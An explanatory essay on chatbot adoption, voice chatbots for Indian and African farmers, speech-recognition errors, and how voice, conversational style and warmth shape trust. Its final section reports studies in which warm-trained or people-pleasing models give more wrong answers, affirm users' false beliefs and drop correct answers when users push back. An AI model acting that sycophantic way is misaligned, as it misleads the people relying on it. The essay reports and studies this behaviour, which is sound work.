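OpenAI changed more than the interface when it released ChatGPT, so we cannot tell from the rush of users how much each change mattered. ChatGPT was also free, open to the public without an application, and usable in any phone's browser. OpenAI had trained the model on conversations too, which its staff said in the same interview had made a big difference.

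The training is especially hard to separate from the interface, because a chat window is useful only if the model treats what someone types as a request, which GPT-3 often failed to do. If a product needs both a simple way to ask and a model that can answer, it makes no sense to ask which deserves more credit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also named several causes in 2023, crediting ease of use, training on human feedback and the interface, according to Analytics India Magazine.

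Use of ChatGPT among American adults has more than doubled since 2023, although people type to it much as they did then. Better models may have contributed to this growth, but the growth alone doesn't prove it, because even an unchanged product can take years to spread as people hear about it. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans who had heard nothing about chatbots fell from 28 to 13 per cent.

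South Korea and Japan offer better evidence, because use there grew unusually fast as the models improved in the local language. Microsoft reports that Korean use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. In Japan, the share of people using AI grew by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. On a broad test of knowledge in Japanese, GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered about 50 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-4o about 80 per cent. On a harder version, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The chat window is a hard way to explain the increases in use, because Koreans and Japanese could already type in their own languages and it was the answers that improved. Microsoft acknowledges other possible causes, including new government policies in Japan, and a rise that follows a release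 does not prove that the release caused it.

The Italian survey gives mixed evidence on whether plain language removed the need for technical confidence. Savoldi and colleagues asked 624 people who had replaced other tools with chatbots why they had switched. Convenience was the most common reason, at 38 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for accuracy, which fits the idea that ease of use matters. But the best predictor of using a chatbot was experience with other language tools, such as translation programs and voice assistants. People's odds of using a chatbot almost doubled with each additional kind of tool they had used. If plain language had removed the need for technical confidence, we would expect such experience to matter less. The link may partly reflect a liking for new technology, but chatbots had still mostly reached people who already used similar tools.

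The chat window was probably necessary for hundreds of millions of people to start using language models, but it was not enough by itself. It explains the initial jump in 2022 better than it explains who joined later.

### Why people do not use chatbots

Pew gave the 2,502 non-users in its survey five possible reasons and asked how much each one applied to them.

| Reason | Major reason (%) | Minor reason (%) |
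|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60 | 23 |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54 | 24 |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45 | 30 |
| Don't know how to use them | 29 | 26 |
| Think others will judge them | 3 | 11 |

A simpler interface would mainly help the 29 per cent of non-users who say that not knowing how to use chatbots is a major reason they don't. Non-users are 51 per cent of adults, so this group is about 15 per cent of all adults. If all of them started using chatbots, total use would rise from 49 to about 64 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people could give several reasons, and someone who doesn't know how to use a chatbot may also worry about privacy or see no point in it.

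The share of non-users who cite not knowing how to use AI depends heavily on the form of the question. Eurostat asked for one main reason, and 64 per cent of non-users said they had no need for AI, while only 14 per cent said they were not sure how to use it. Spain's statistics office, INE, reports figures for each of several reasons. In Spain, 67 per cent had no need for AI, close to the EU figure, but 43 per cent did not know how to use it. Lack of skill seems to be a common reason for not using AI, but seldom the main one.

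Some people who lack skill might also need teaching or assurances rather than a simpler product. Savoldi and colleagues divided their 373 non-users into those who didn't know about chatbots or couldn't use them (40.5 per cent) and those who had decided against them (59.5 per cent). In the first group, 70 per cent said that help with understanding and using chatbots might change their minds. A class or a patient relative could provide that help as well as a redesign. Both groups also wanted assurances about privacy and reliability, which have little to do with how easy a chatbot is to use.

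People who aren't interested in chatbots now may become interested later. Those who have never seen a chatbot explain a tax letter, for example, may not know what they would use one for, and 30 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that they had heard nothing about chatbots. An easier product might interest some of them because it would take less effort to try. Companies can also put AI into products that people already use. Sixty per cent of American adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots, and they can do this without opening a new app or learning anything.

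Disliking AI does not reliably keep people from using it. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, yet 48 per cent of them expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years and only 14 per cent expect it to do good. Among those 65 and over, who use chatbots the least, 35 per cent expect harm.

Non-users' expectations suggest that growth will continue. Two-thirds say they are unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, 16 per cent say they are somewhat likely to, and about 4 per cent say they are very or extremely likely to. If everyone in the last two groups started, and no current users stopped, use would rise by about 10 points in a year, roughly the average pace since August 2024. People often don't do what they tell a survey they might, but some who said they were unlikely to start will.

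These surveys probably miss many people who don't use chatbots because they have trouble reading or typing. Pew conducted all but 189 of its 5,119 interviews through an online questionnaire, and Savoldi and colleagues recruited through social media, messaging apps and news sites. Someone who struggles to read a chatbot's answer would struggle with those questionnaires too. Not knowing how to use a chatbot may therefore be a more common obstacle than either survey suggests, particularly in countries where many adults cannot read.

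## Voice access for people who cannot easily read or type

Someone who cannot read an online questionnaire can often hold a phone conversation. Companies, charities and governments now run voice chatbots, and many of those in India and Africa are for farmers. The EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit that backs such services, argues on its website that the interface is the obstacle that keeps most Indians from using public services, and that voice AI "removes that obstacle entirely".

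### What voice removes and what it leaves

Voice removes more obstacles when people can reach the service by an ordinary phone call.

| What the user needs | Typed chatbot | Voice in an app | Voice by phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| To read and type | Yes | A little, to find the app and start it | No |
| To see the screen | Yes, unless a program reads it aloud | A little | No |
| A smartphone and mobile data | Usually | Yes | No |
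| A network connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speech the software can understand | No | Yes | Yes |
| An idea of what to ask | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Voice also helps people who speak a language they never learned to write, or find its script hard to type. FarmerChat, an app from the non-profit Digital Green, works in more than 20 languages, and its users ask five questions aloud for every one they type, according to Rajaram in *Ask, and they receive*. But farmers with little land are less likely to own a smartphone, so many of them ask an extension worker (an adviser who visits farms) instead.

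A phone line can reach such farmers directly. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services that teams built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. WhatsApp worked well for younger users, but phone lines were essential for reaching groups such as women farmers and older people, who more often lacked a suitable phone or the skills to use one.

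Poor mobile coverage remains a problem. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a study of a farm advice service in Ghana, 36 farmers named it as their main difficulty. These services also take much longer to respond than the latest version of ChatGPT Voice. When a Kenyan farmer asks in Swahili when to plant beans, the service may translate the question into English, look up the weather and the planting advice, and translate the answer back, which takes five to eight seconds. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, partly by using servers in the same country, but what must have been about four minutes was still just under ten seconds.

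EkStep says a voice service costs less than one rupee (about one US cent) a minute to run. That is cheap compared with sending an adviser to a village, but someone has to pay for every minute used.

Deciding what to ask can be harder for users than asking it. Digital Green found that first-time users hesitated to record a question and found it easier to tap pictures and videos. It therefore moved from the messaging service Telegram to its own app, which could show more pictures and videos. But users need a smartphone to see them, a barrier that the phone line had removed.

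Users also have to understand the answer and be able to act on it. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the five services, 33 per cent said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less education were more likely to say so. The share among smallholders generally is probably higher, because 30 per cent of those surveyed had a degree or similar qualification, far more than among smallholders as a whole. Among farmers who had not followed the advice, half said they could not get or afford the supplies. *Customized Advisory Services in India* (2025), by Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that sends advice to farmers' phones, describes a similar pattern in an older kind of phone service. Women, poorer farmers and those with little education often used it less intensively than others.

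### Small comparisons with other interfaces

*FarmChat* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test of a system that answered spoken questions using information the team had gathered from call-centre records and local experts. The system is unrelated to FarmerChat. Thirty-four farmers near Ranchi, in eastern India, compared a version that only spoke with one that also showed text. Their preference depended partly on how well they could read and how used they were to digital devices. Replacing text with voice for everyone would therefore make the product worse for some people.

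Chaitra, Voora and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison with a conventional app in *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access*. They asked 15 low-paid workers at an Indian university, mostly cleaners and security guards, to find a government welfare scheme that suited them, using each of two apps on the same phone. The government's app, myScheme, uses a form, while Prabodhini, which the researchers built on GPT-4o, lets people describe their situation aloud or in writing. One man said which village he came from and that he wanted to open a stationery shop, and asked which schemes he could use.

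All 15 people got a list of schemes from Prabodhini, in 49 seconds on average. Nine got one from myScheme, in 118 seconds on average, and only two of those managed without help. The two averages cover different groups, but the nine who finished on both apps were all faster with Prabodhini, averaging 44 seconds.

The study cannot show how much of this was due to voice. Twelve of the 15 spoke Telugu, which Prabodhini supported and myScheme did not. Users also had to state on the form whether they lived in an "urban" or "rural" area and worked in the "organised" or "unorganised" sector, terms that many found baffling. A typed chatbot in Telugu would have removed both problems. Only two people who finished on both apps spoke Hindi, which myScheme does support. Both were faster with Prabodhini (62 seconds against 197, and 3 against 51). That fits an advantage for conversation even without a language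 barrier, but two people are too few to establish one.

Five participants had trouble with the microphone, often because they could not tell whether the app was listening. They took an average of 95 seconds to get a list of schemes from Prabodhini, compared with 26 seconds for the other ten. Chaitra and colleagues did not score whether the schemes listed were the right ones.

People may also keep using a chatbot longer than a dashboard. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a 90-day pilot in which five participants first had a dashboard of readings from sensors in their fields, then a WhatsApp chatbot that could discuss the same readings in text or speech. They looked at the dashboard less and less, but used the chatbot nearly every day. Since everyone had the dashboard first, novelty or a busier point in the season could explain part of the difference.

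### When the software mishears

To measure how well a speech recogniser works, researchers compare its transcript with one that a person made from the same recording. The word error rate is

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word nobody said.

Suppose a farmer asks in Hindi, "Gehun mein paani kab dena chahiye?", meaning "When should I water the wheat?" If the speech recogniser hears *gaon* (village) instead of *gehun* (wheat), the chatbot receives a question about when to supply water to the village. It might reply with the hours of the public water supply, when the farmer needed to know at what stage of growth to irrigate. One word in six is wrong, so the word error rate is 17 per cent. Dropping the last word, *chahiye* (should), would produce the same error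 rate, but the question would still make sense.

*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) reports that speech recognisers confused "wheat" with "village" in questions that farmers and extension workers had recorded in FarmerChat. The researchers, who work for Digital Green, tested ten recognisers on 10,934 recordings in three languages. They then had GPT-4o judge whether the best recogniser's transcripts would lead to the same advice as the correct ones.

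| Language | Lowest word error rate (%) | Transcripts good enough for the same advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 16.2 | 63 |
| Telugu | 33.2 | 73 |
| Odia | 35.1 | 50 |

Even in Hindi, more than a third of the transcripts would have led to different advice or made no sense. Telugu did better than Hindi on this measure despite twice the error rate, perhaps because the questions were shorter or the errors fell on less important words. GPT-4o's ratings may also have been inconsistent across languages, and nobody checked them against those of human experts. The recordings end in February 2025, and newer speech recognisers probably make fewer mistakes.

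Chandrashekar and colleagues also calculated a weighted error rate, in which words for crops, pests and farming practices count four times as much as ordinary words. If *wheat* has a weight of four in the example and the other five words have a weight of one each, mishearing *wheat* gives a weighted error rate of 4/9, or 44 per cent, while dropping *chahiye* gives 11 per cent. Google's Speech-to-Text had the lowest ordinary error rate in Hindi, but its weighted rate was 24.5 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

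Background talk was the most common problem with the recordings, because farmers often ask questions in a group. Another Google recogniser, Chirp 3, had an 88 per cent error rate in Hindi when it transcribed everyone, but 30 per cent when the researchers kept only the main speaker's words.

Performance in one language is a poor guide to performance in another. Google's Speech-to-Text had an error rate of 16 per cent in Hindi and 71 per cent in Odia, although the Odia recordings were noisier. OpenAI's Whisper reached 126 per cent in Odia, which is possible because added words count as errors. Collis and colleagues had little trouble offering services in English, Hindi and Swahili, but often could not get good enough results in languages such as Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar. Many of the people who most need a spoken service, including farmers who cannot read, speak languages like these.

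Translation can add errors to those made in transcription. In one case, the system transcribed a farmer's Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" as a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes and searched for advice on mosquitoes. In another, translation software translated some spellings of the word for paddy as "money". Someone who can read may notice the wrong word on the screen and correct it, but a caller hears only the answer. The chatbot could repeat the question back ("You want to know when to water wheat?"), though this would make every call longer.

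### Accents, age and disability

An average error rate can hide large differences between speakers. If a recogniser gets 10 per cent of words wrong for nine callers and 60 per cent wrong for the tenth, the average is 15 per cent, but the tenth caller cannot use the service. High error rates are most likely for people who sound unlike the recordings used to train the recogniser, whether because of a regional accent, old age or a medical condition.

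Voice has both benefits and drawbacks for disabled people. It clearly helps those who can speak easily but cannot use a keyboard, for example because of a tremor or paralysis. Blind people could already use typed chatbots with a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. Voice saves them from hunting for the text box and the right button, but they miss part of the answer if the chatbot puts it on a visual card and doesn't read it out.

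Voice can make things worse for people with impaired speech. A stroke, Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy can make words hard to recognise, and a person who stammers may pause for so long that the chatbot treats the question as finished and starts answering. Full-duplex systems, which can listen and speak at the same time, could in principle handle such pauses better. People who are deaf or cannot speak may be unable to use a phone line, and a service that drops text to reach people who cannot read shuts them out.

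### Farm Vaidya

Farm Vaidya, an Indian start-up, set out to solve several of these problems for Telugu-speaking farmers in south-eastern India. Farmers phone a voice chatbot to ask about topics such as pests, fertiliser and the weather. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) is the main account of its development. Ramadugo is the company's chief executive, and Babu is a researcher at the International Food Policy Research Institute, which advised the project.

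The company first used open-source speech recognisers and found that they got at least half the words wrong in the field. Dialect, slang and farm noise contributed, and most recognisers had been trained on recordings of people reading aloud or speaking in a studio. The figure is believable, since Meta's open model got 67.5 per cent of words wrong in Telugu in a test by Chandrashekar and colleagues. An open model from Vaani, an Indian research project, did better, with 38.7 per cent wrong.

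Farm Vaidya responded by recording real conversations between farmers to train its own speech recogniser. It aims for an error rate below 3 per cent, less than a tenth of the lowest Telugu error rate in the Digital Green test. Its staff also went from village to village collecting more than 5,000 local words, such as names for crops and pests, that were not in any textbook or dataset. When a word is missing from a recogniser's training data, the recogniser tends to replace it with a similar word that was included. Even if it gets the sounds right, the language model may not link a village name for a pest to the name an official guide uses for the same insect.

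The third problem was wrong advice. An error in a pesticide dose can destroy a crop, so Farm Vaidya limited the chatbot to material published by universities and government agencies. The software finds the passages that best match the question, and the language model writes its answer from them. The developers also had the chatbot ask questions before answering, as a crop scientist would.

Restricting the sources keeps out bad advice from the open web, but if the system mishears a farmer's question, the chatbot may still give an accurate answer about the wrong crop. Collis and colleagues also warn that a model can make things up even when it writes from reliable documents. Because a closed collection also has gaps, FarmerChat lets the model draw on its general knowledge when the collection has no answer, for example to suggest an alternative to a pesticide that the farmer has already tried.

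Babu and Ramadugo report that the trial version handled more than 5,000 minutes of conversation in Telugu and Tamil. They do not report the error rate after the improvements, the share of answers that were correct, or any effect on harvests. Their figure of 90 million Telugu-speaking farmers is closer to the total number of Telugu speakers. Their post usefully lists what goes wrong when people use a voice chatbot outside the laboratory, but it does not show how well the company fixed those problems.

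The Indian government runs Bharati AI, a voice assistant that farmers can reach with a phone call, according to Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026). In November 2026 the state of Telangana moved to offer services from the platform in Telugu, the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy reported.

### Sarlaben and the difference between reach and use

Amul, a dairy cooperative in the Indian state of Gujarat, launched a voice assistant called Sarlaben in February 2026. Farmers call a number or open Amul's app and ask in Gujarati about the health, feeding or breeding of their animals. Amul keeps a record of each animal's feed, illnesses and milking, according to Co-op News' *World’s largest dairy co-op Amul launches AI farm assistant*, and Sarlaben can use these records. Callers may therefore find it easier to ask a useful question, without having to describe a cow's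 history. Plivo, the company that handles the calls, says farmers need no smartphone or data plan.

EkStep, Amul's partner in the project, states that Sarlaben "serves 3.6 million dairy farmers across 18,600 villages". Those are the numbers of farmers and villages in the cooperative, so they describe whom Sarlaben is meant to reach. The one million users AI News mentions are people who have downloaded the Amul app, which also does other things. None of these figures shows how many farmers have asked Sarlaben a question or how many called again.

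A service can reach far more people than use it. Kisan Sarathi, an Indian government service that connects farmers with human experts, had 29.5 million registered farmers by June 2026, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). It had handled 1.92 million questions in five years, about one for every 15 registered farmers. Nearly all the farmers had signed up in person at a local farm science centre, so registering did not mean they had tried the service.

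Kisan e-Mitra, a government voice chatbot, has answered more than 8.2 million questions from farmers about welfare payments, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. This shows demand for a spoken service, although a few frequent callers could account for many of the questions. In early 2026, 20 organisations used voice chatbots in an EkStep programme that reached about 5 million people and used 7.4 million minutes, an average of about a minute and a half per person. That is long enough for a short survey or a reminder, but hardly long enough to discuss a problem such as a sick cow.

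### Effects on harvests

Advice by phone can improve harvests. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomised the rollout of a phone-based service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Farmers with access knew more about recommended practices and followed more of them. Their yields rose modestly, and they were much less likely to lose a crop. The benefits were mostly in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, where harvests rose by up to 9 per cent and severe crop losses fell by up to 21 per cent.

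The trial shows what good advice can do when it reaches a farmer's phone, but the service it tested was not an AI chatbot. A chatbot can answer the farmer's own question, but it has to recognize the farmer's speech correctly, and no expert has checked its answer.

AI can help with phone advice without holding a conversation. In a trial with 28,796 coffee farmers in southern India, PxD sent one group weekly messages that people had written and recorded, a second group messages that AI had written and spoken, and a third group AI-written messages in a human voice. PxD's *AI in Digital Advisory Generation* reports that, in preliminary results, farmers listened to slightly more of the AI-written messages. But PxD also found that the AI versions were longer and sometimes left out technical details or the steps farmers were supposed to take, so farmers could listen to more of a message and still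 learn less from it.

Three registered trials of conversational farm advisers are still under way. In the largest, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, Abate (2025) plans to randomise 600 Kenyan villages. Households in half of them get help installing FarmerChat and advice on phrasing questions, and the researchers will measure knowledge, farming practices, yields and income until March 2027. The second, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027. In the third, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, every farmer in 240 Nigerian villages can use the AI adviser, so the trial can compare ways of presenting advice but cannot show how farmers would have done without it.

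The Kenyan trial should provide the first good estimate of how a farming chatbot affects income. But because the trial uses an app, it will provide little evidence about farmers who have only a basic phone, who benefit most from a voice line.

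## How conversation and voice affect trust

A farmer who phones for advice hears a fluent answer and has to decide whether to act on it. People may respond to a talking machine as they would to a person, which could make the answer more believable. A natural voice, the word "I", a confident tone, a long explanation or a friendly manner could also make it more believable, though none of these is a reliable sign that the answer is correct.

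### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when a person's confidence in a chatbot matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and a user accepts 95 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, this user accepts 76 of the 80 right ones and 19 of the 20 wrong ones. The table compares this user with two others and counts both accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as mistakes.

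| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of all answers | 76 | 19 | 23 |
| Accepts 80% of all answers | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| Accepts 95% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones | 76 | 5 | 9 |

The first user acts as though the chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time. Becoming more suspicious would not help if they still couldn't tell good answers from bad. The second user accepts answers at exactly the rate the chatbot gets them right, but makes more mistakes than the first because most of the answers they reject are correct. Only the third user, who spots most of the errors, does better than the first.

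Accepting most of a chatbot's answers doesn't prove that someone trusts it too much. A person who knows that a chatbot is wrong one time in five may sensibly check every drug dose it gives, because a wrong dose can kill, but accept all its film recommendations, because a bad film only wastes an evening.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) reviews older automation research that distinguishes misuse (relying on a system beyond its competence) from disuse (neglecting a system that works). If a pleasant voice makes people accept right and wrong answers alike, it will reduce disuse and increase misuse. Whether that is good on balance depends on how accurate the chatbot is and how sceptical its users were to begin with.

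### Automatic social responses

Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. Out of politeness, for example, people will probably be kinder about a book when its author asks how they liked it than when someone else asks. Reeves and Nass reported that people are also kinder about a computer's performance when that same computer asks the question.

The original experiment took place at Stanford University in the early 1990s. Students read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and took a test on them. The computer then marked the test and displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who rated its performance on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. The computer had no face or voice and its text never used the word "I", so the result suggested that people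 need very little encouragement to respond socially to a machine.

However, the original study had only ten students in each group, and its finding has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original script with 132 people in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average score of 5.7. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the missing gap, because the original gap was about one and a half standard deviations and the new study had a good chance of finding one a third of that size.

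Heyselaar suspects that the effect depends on novelty, since a computer that commented on a person's work was strange in the early 1990s. She also suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers are connected. The scores fit this second explanation, because both of her groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group did in the original study. But ratings from different countries 30 years apart are hard to compare.

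*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that chatbots will still produce the effect, because they are newer than desktop computers and behave more like people. If novelty is the cause, though, the effect should fade as chatbots become familiar.

When people respond socially to machines, they seem to do so less than with other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to defer to or win over an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also found that people behaved differently towards computers than towards people in a typed conversation.

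Being polite to a computer is also different from trusting it. A student who tells a computer that it taught well, just to be polite, may not believe what it taught. To find out whether conversation makes people believe a computer more, researchers have to ask them whether they believe its answers.

### A voice and the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a voice by giving 2,165 American adults the same answers with or without one. Each person clicked to ask 20 set questions, such as how hot chicken must get to be safe or whether a certain drug has dangerous side effects. The study randomly assigned people either to only read the answers or to also hear a synthetic female voice read them aloud. It also randomly varied whether each answer began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

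People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. The voice also made the system seem more human, but by less than one point on a 25-point scale. Each group had more than 1,000 people, so even this small difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Overall, the voice did not affect how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought it was to rely on the answers, or how likely they were to say they would check the answers elsewhere. Its effect on perceived accuracy was stronger for questions about health conditions than for those about medicines and careers.

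The word "I" had even less effect, with no general change in how human or accurate the system seemed. It made answers about medicines seem more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers seem less accurate and more risky. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may sound like an expert speaking when the topic is medicines, but like someone giving an opinion when it is careers. That is possible, but with five topics and several ratings, some such differences could also be due to chance.

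*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a design similar to the earlier study's to compare 1,530 Americans from four generations. Adding speech again made answers seem more accurate, by a similar amount in every generation, and the use of "I" again had no general effect. People aged 18 to 26 trusted the system least, with or without the voice, although that age group uses chatbots the most. Much of the same team ran both studies, so this is weaker confirmation than an independent group's would be.

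In both studies, people who heard the voice could also read the text, whereas someone on a phone line can only listen. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* comes closer to that situation, with two experiments comparing a voice assistant, a written chat and static text. People found information more credible when it came in a conversation, and also when they heard it instead of reading it. Conversation seemed to increase credibility partly through social presence, the feeling that someone is there. Enjoyment is an unlikely explanation, since people tended to enjoy the voice assistant least.

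But the participants only watched or listened to what they took to be someone else's conversation. The researchers expect conversation to have a stronger effect when people ask their own questions, because they would feel more of a social presence. The effect could instead be weaker, since people could press the chatbot on anything that sounds wrong.

Presenting information as a conversation can also affect people's choices. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people chose between restaurants using incomplete information. Some saw it in screenshots from the review site Yelp, while others read or heard it as a conversation. The conversational form changed what people chose in the first experiment, and a second experiment repeated the test with Google Assistant as the source. The restaurants and the friend who had supposedly looked them up were imaginary, so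 the choices had no real consequences.

Human-sounding wording may matter less than it used to. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* reports a near-repeat of a 2019 experiment on customer-service chatbots that wrote in a personal, conversational style. The style still gave people a stronger sense that someone was there, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. As with politeness to computers, people may have got used to the style.

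One common argument is that these cues make a chatbot seem human, and that people trust what seems human. Cohn and colleagues (2024) found that people who rated the system as more human also rated it as more trustworthy, but their scale for human-likeness included a rating of competence, and anyone who thinks a system is competent will tend to trust it. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separates the belief that a chatbot is intelligent from the belief that it has feelings or consciousness. Only the belief that it is intelligent is an obvious reason to believe its answers, and a single score for human-likeness mixes the two.

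### Confident wording and explanations

In experiments, a chatbot that sounds certain seems more competent than one that sounds unsure, and people are more likely to choose it as their main source of information. Having a chatbot express doubt can therefore reduce overreliance, but only if it does so where its answers are more likely to be wrong.

If the chatbot that gets 20 answers in 100 wrong adds "I'm not sure" to 20 answers at random, about four of those 20 will be wrong, and a user who checks only those will miss the other 16 errors. If 15 of the 20 warnings fall on wrong answers, the same amount of checking misses only five errors. InstructGPT's caution about the cannonball and the pumpkin was useless, like the random warnings.

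A voice can convey doubt through hesitation as well as words. Cohn and colleagues recommended in 2024 that designers use a voice only when the model is likely to be right, or else make the voice sound unsure and name its sources. The first option is difficult now that people talk to chatbots about almost everything.

Explanations are another way to make an answer convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began by having people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT's help. Explanations, sources and contradictions seemed likely to affect whether people relied on an answer. One participant wanted more explanation of why an answer was correct, and another trusted ChatGPT less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. Both reactions are reasonable, because an explanation gives the reader something to check and contradictions are a sign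 of error.

A model can also explain a wrong answer fluently. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested this by asking people to check AI-generated answers, some of them wrong, against a document. One condition gave them only the full document, a second added a search tool that picked out relevant passages, and a third added a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages helped people work faster with about the same quality as the full document. The explanations also made people faster, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate. There was some evidence that the problem was worse with long answers.

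This result is a reason to show people the evidence and let them judge it. That is harder to do by voice, because an explanation fits into a spoken conversation more easily than a passage from a source does.

People also learn from a chatbot's record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some people discussed quiz questions with an AI assistant, while others saw only a line giving the assistant's answer. In both groups, the assistant was helpful for some people and unhelpful for others, and only some people found out the right answers afterwards. A helpful record made the assistant more persuasive, but conversation did not significantly strengthen this effect. The researchers suggest that people may just have been learning how often the advice was good, as they would with any other clue.

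This result counts against the idea that conversation makes people trust an AI regardless of how well it performs. But it covers only how trust responds to past performance, so a conversation could still make a first answer more convincing. Outside a quiz, people often never find out whether the advice was right, which makes it much harder to learn from the AI's record.

### Warmth

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as how far its answers lead users to infer good intentions. Believing that a chatbot means well is close to half of trusting it, so we would expect warmth to affect trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,000 interactions and found that people trusted a chatbot more when it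 seemed warm, competent and able to understand how they felt. Some of these links may arise because people who like a chatbot rate it highly on everything.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warm models are as accurate as others. If they are, more trust in them would do little harm. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

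| Questions and what the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| All questions, nothing added | 7.4 |
| All questions, user says they are sad | 11.9 |
| All questions, user states a false belief | 11.0 |

Coughing can't stop a heart attack, and most models say so when asked. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model might instead begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". People usually quote the paper's summary, which reports that warmth raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase for plain questions was 7.4 points.

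The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a cold style, and trained three of the models on those. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, made the warm models less reliable. The first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included this check for only two models. When *Nature* published the research in April 2026, the title had changed from "makes them less reliable" to the weaker "can reduce accuracy".

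In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. They note that the original work did not compare the warm models with neutral ones, trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They added this comparison, using about ten times as many conversations and three mostly smaller models, and found that the neutral models got worse too. One model's score on questions about common falsehoods fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either kind of training. Across the three sets of questions that both teams used in much the same way, the warm and neutral models' average scores were within one percentage point of each other. Shi and colleagues conclude that the decline came from training on casual conversations that looked nothing like the test questions.

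Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result. If training on these conversations were the whole problem, the cold models should have got worse too. The findings could be compatible if training on chat does some harm that a direct style can offset but a warm style cannot. The much larger training set may also have done more harm, hiding the effect of warmth.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter. They trained models on questions closer to the tests, with answers that were either warm throughout or varied in tone to suit the situation, such as professional for medicine and firm for mistaken users. Most of the general damage disappeared. But on a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure, uniform warmth lowered the scores of all three models, in one case from 50 to 27 per cent. Each model scored higher when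 trained on the varied tone than on uniform warmth.

Ordinary tests can miss a chatbot's tendency to abandon correct answers when users push back. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a model's usual manner with three personas, one objective and two designed to please. All four versions did about equally well on neutral questions. When a simulated user kept challenging their answers, the objective version finished with 82 per cent correct, the usual one with 60 per cent and the most sycophantic with 9 per cent. The most sycophantic persona was an extreme case that few companies would release.

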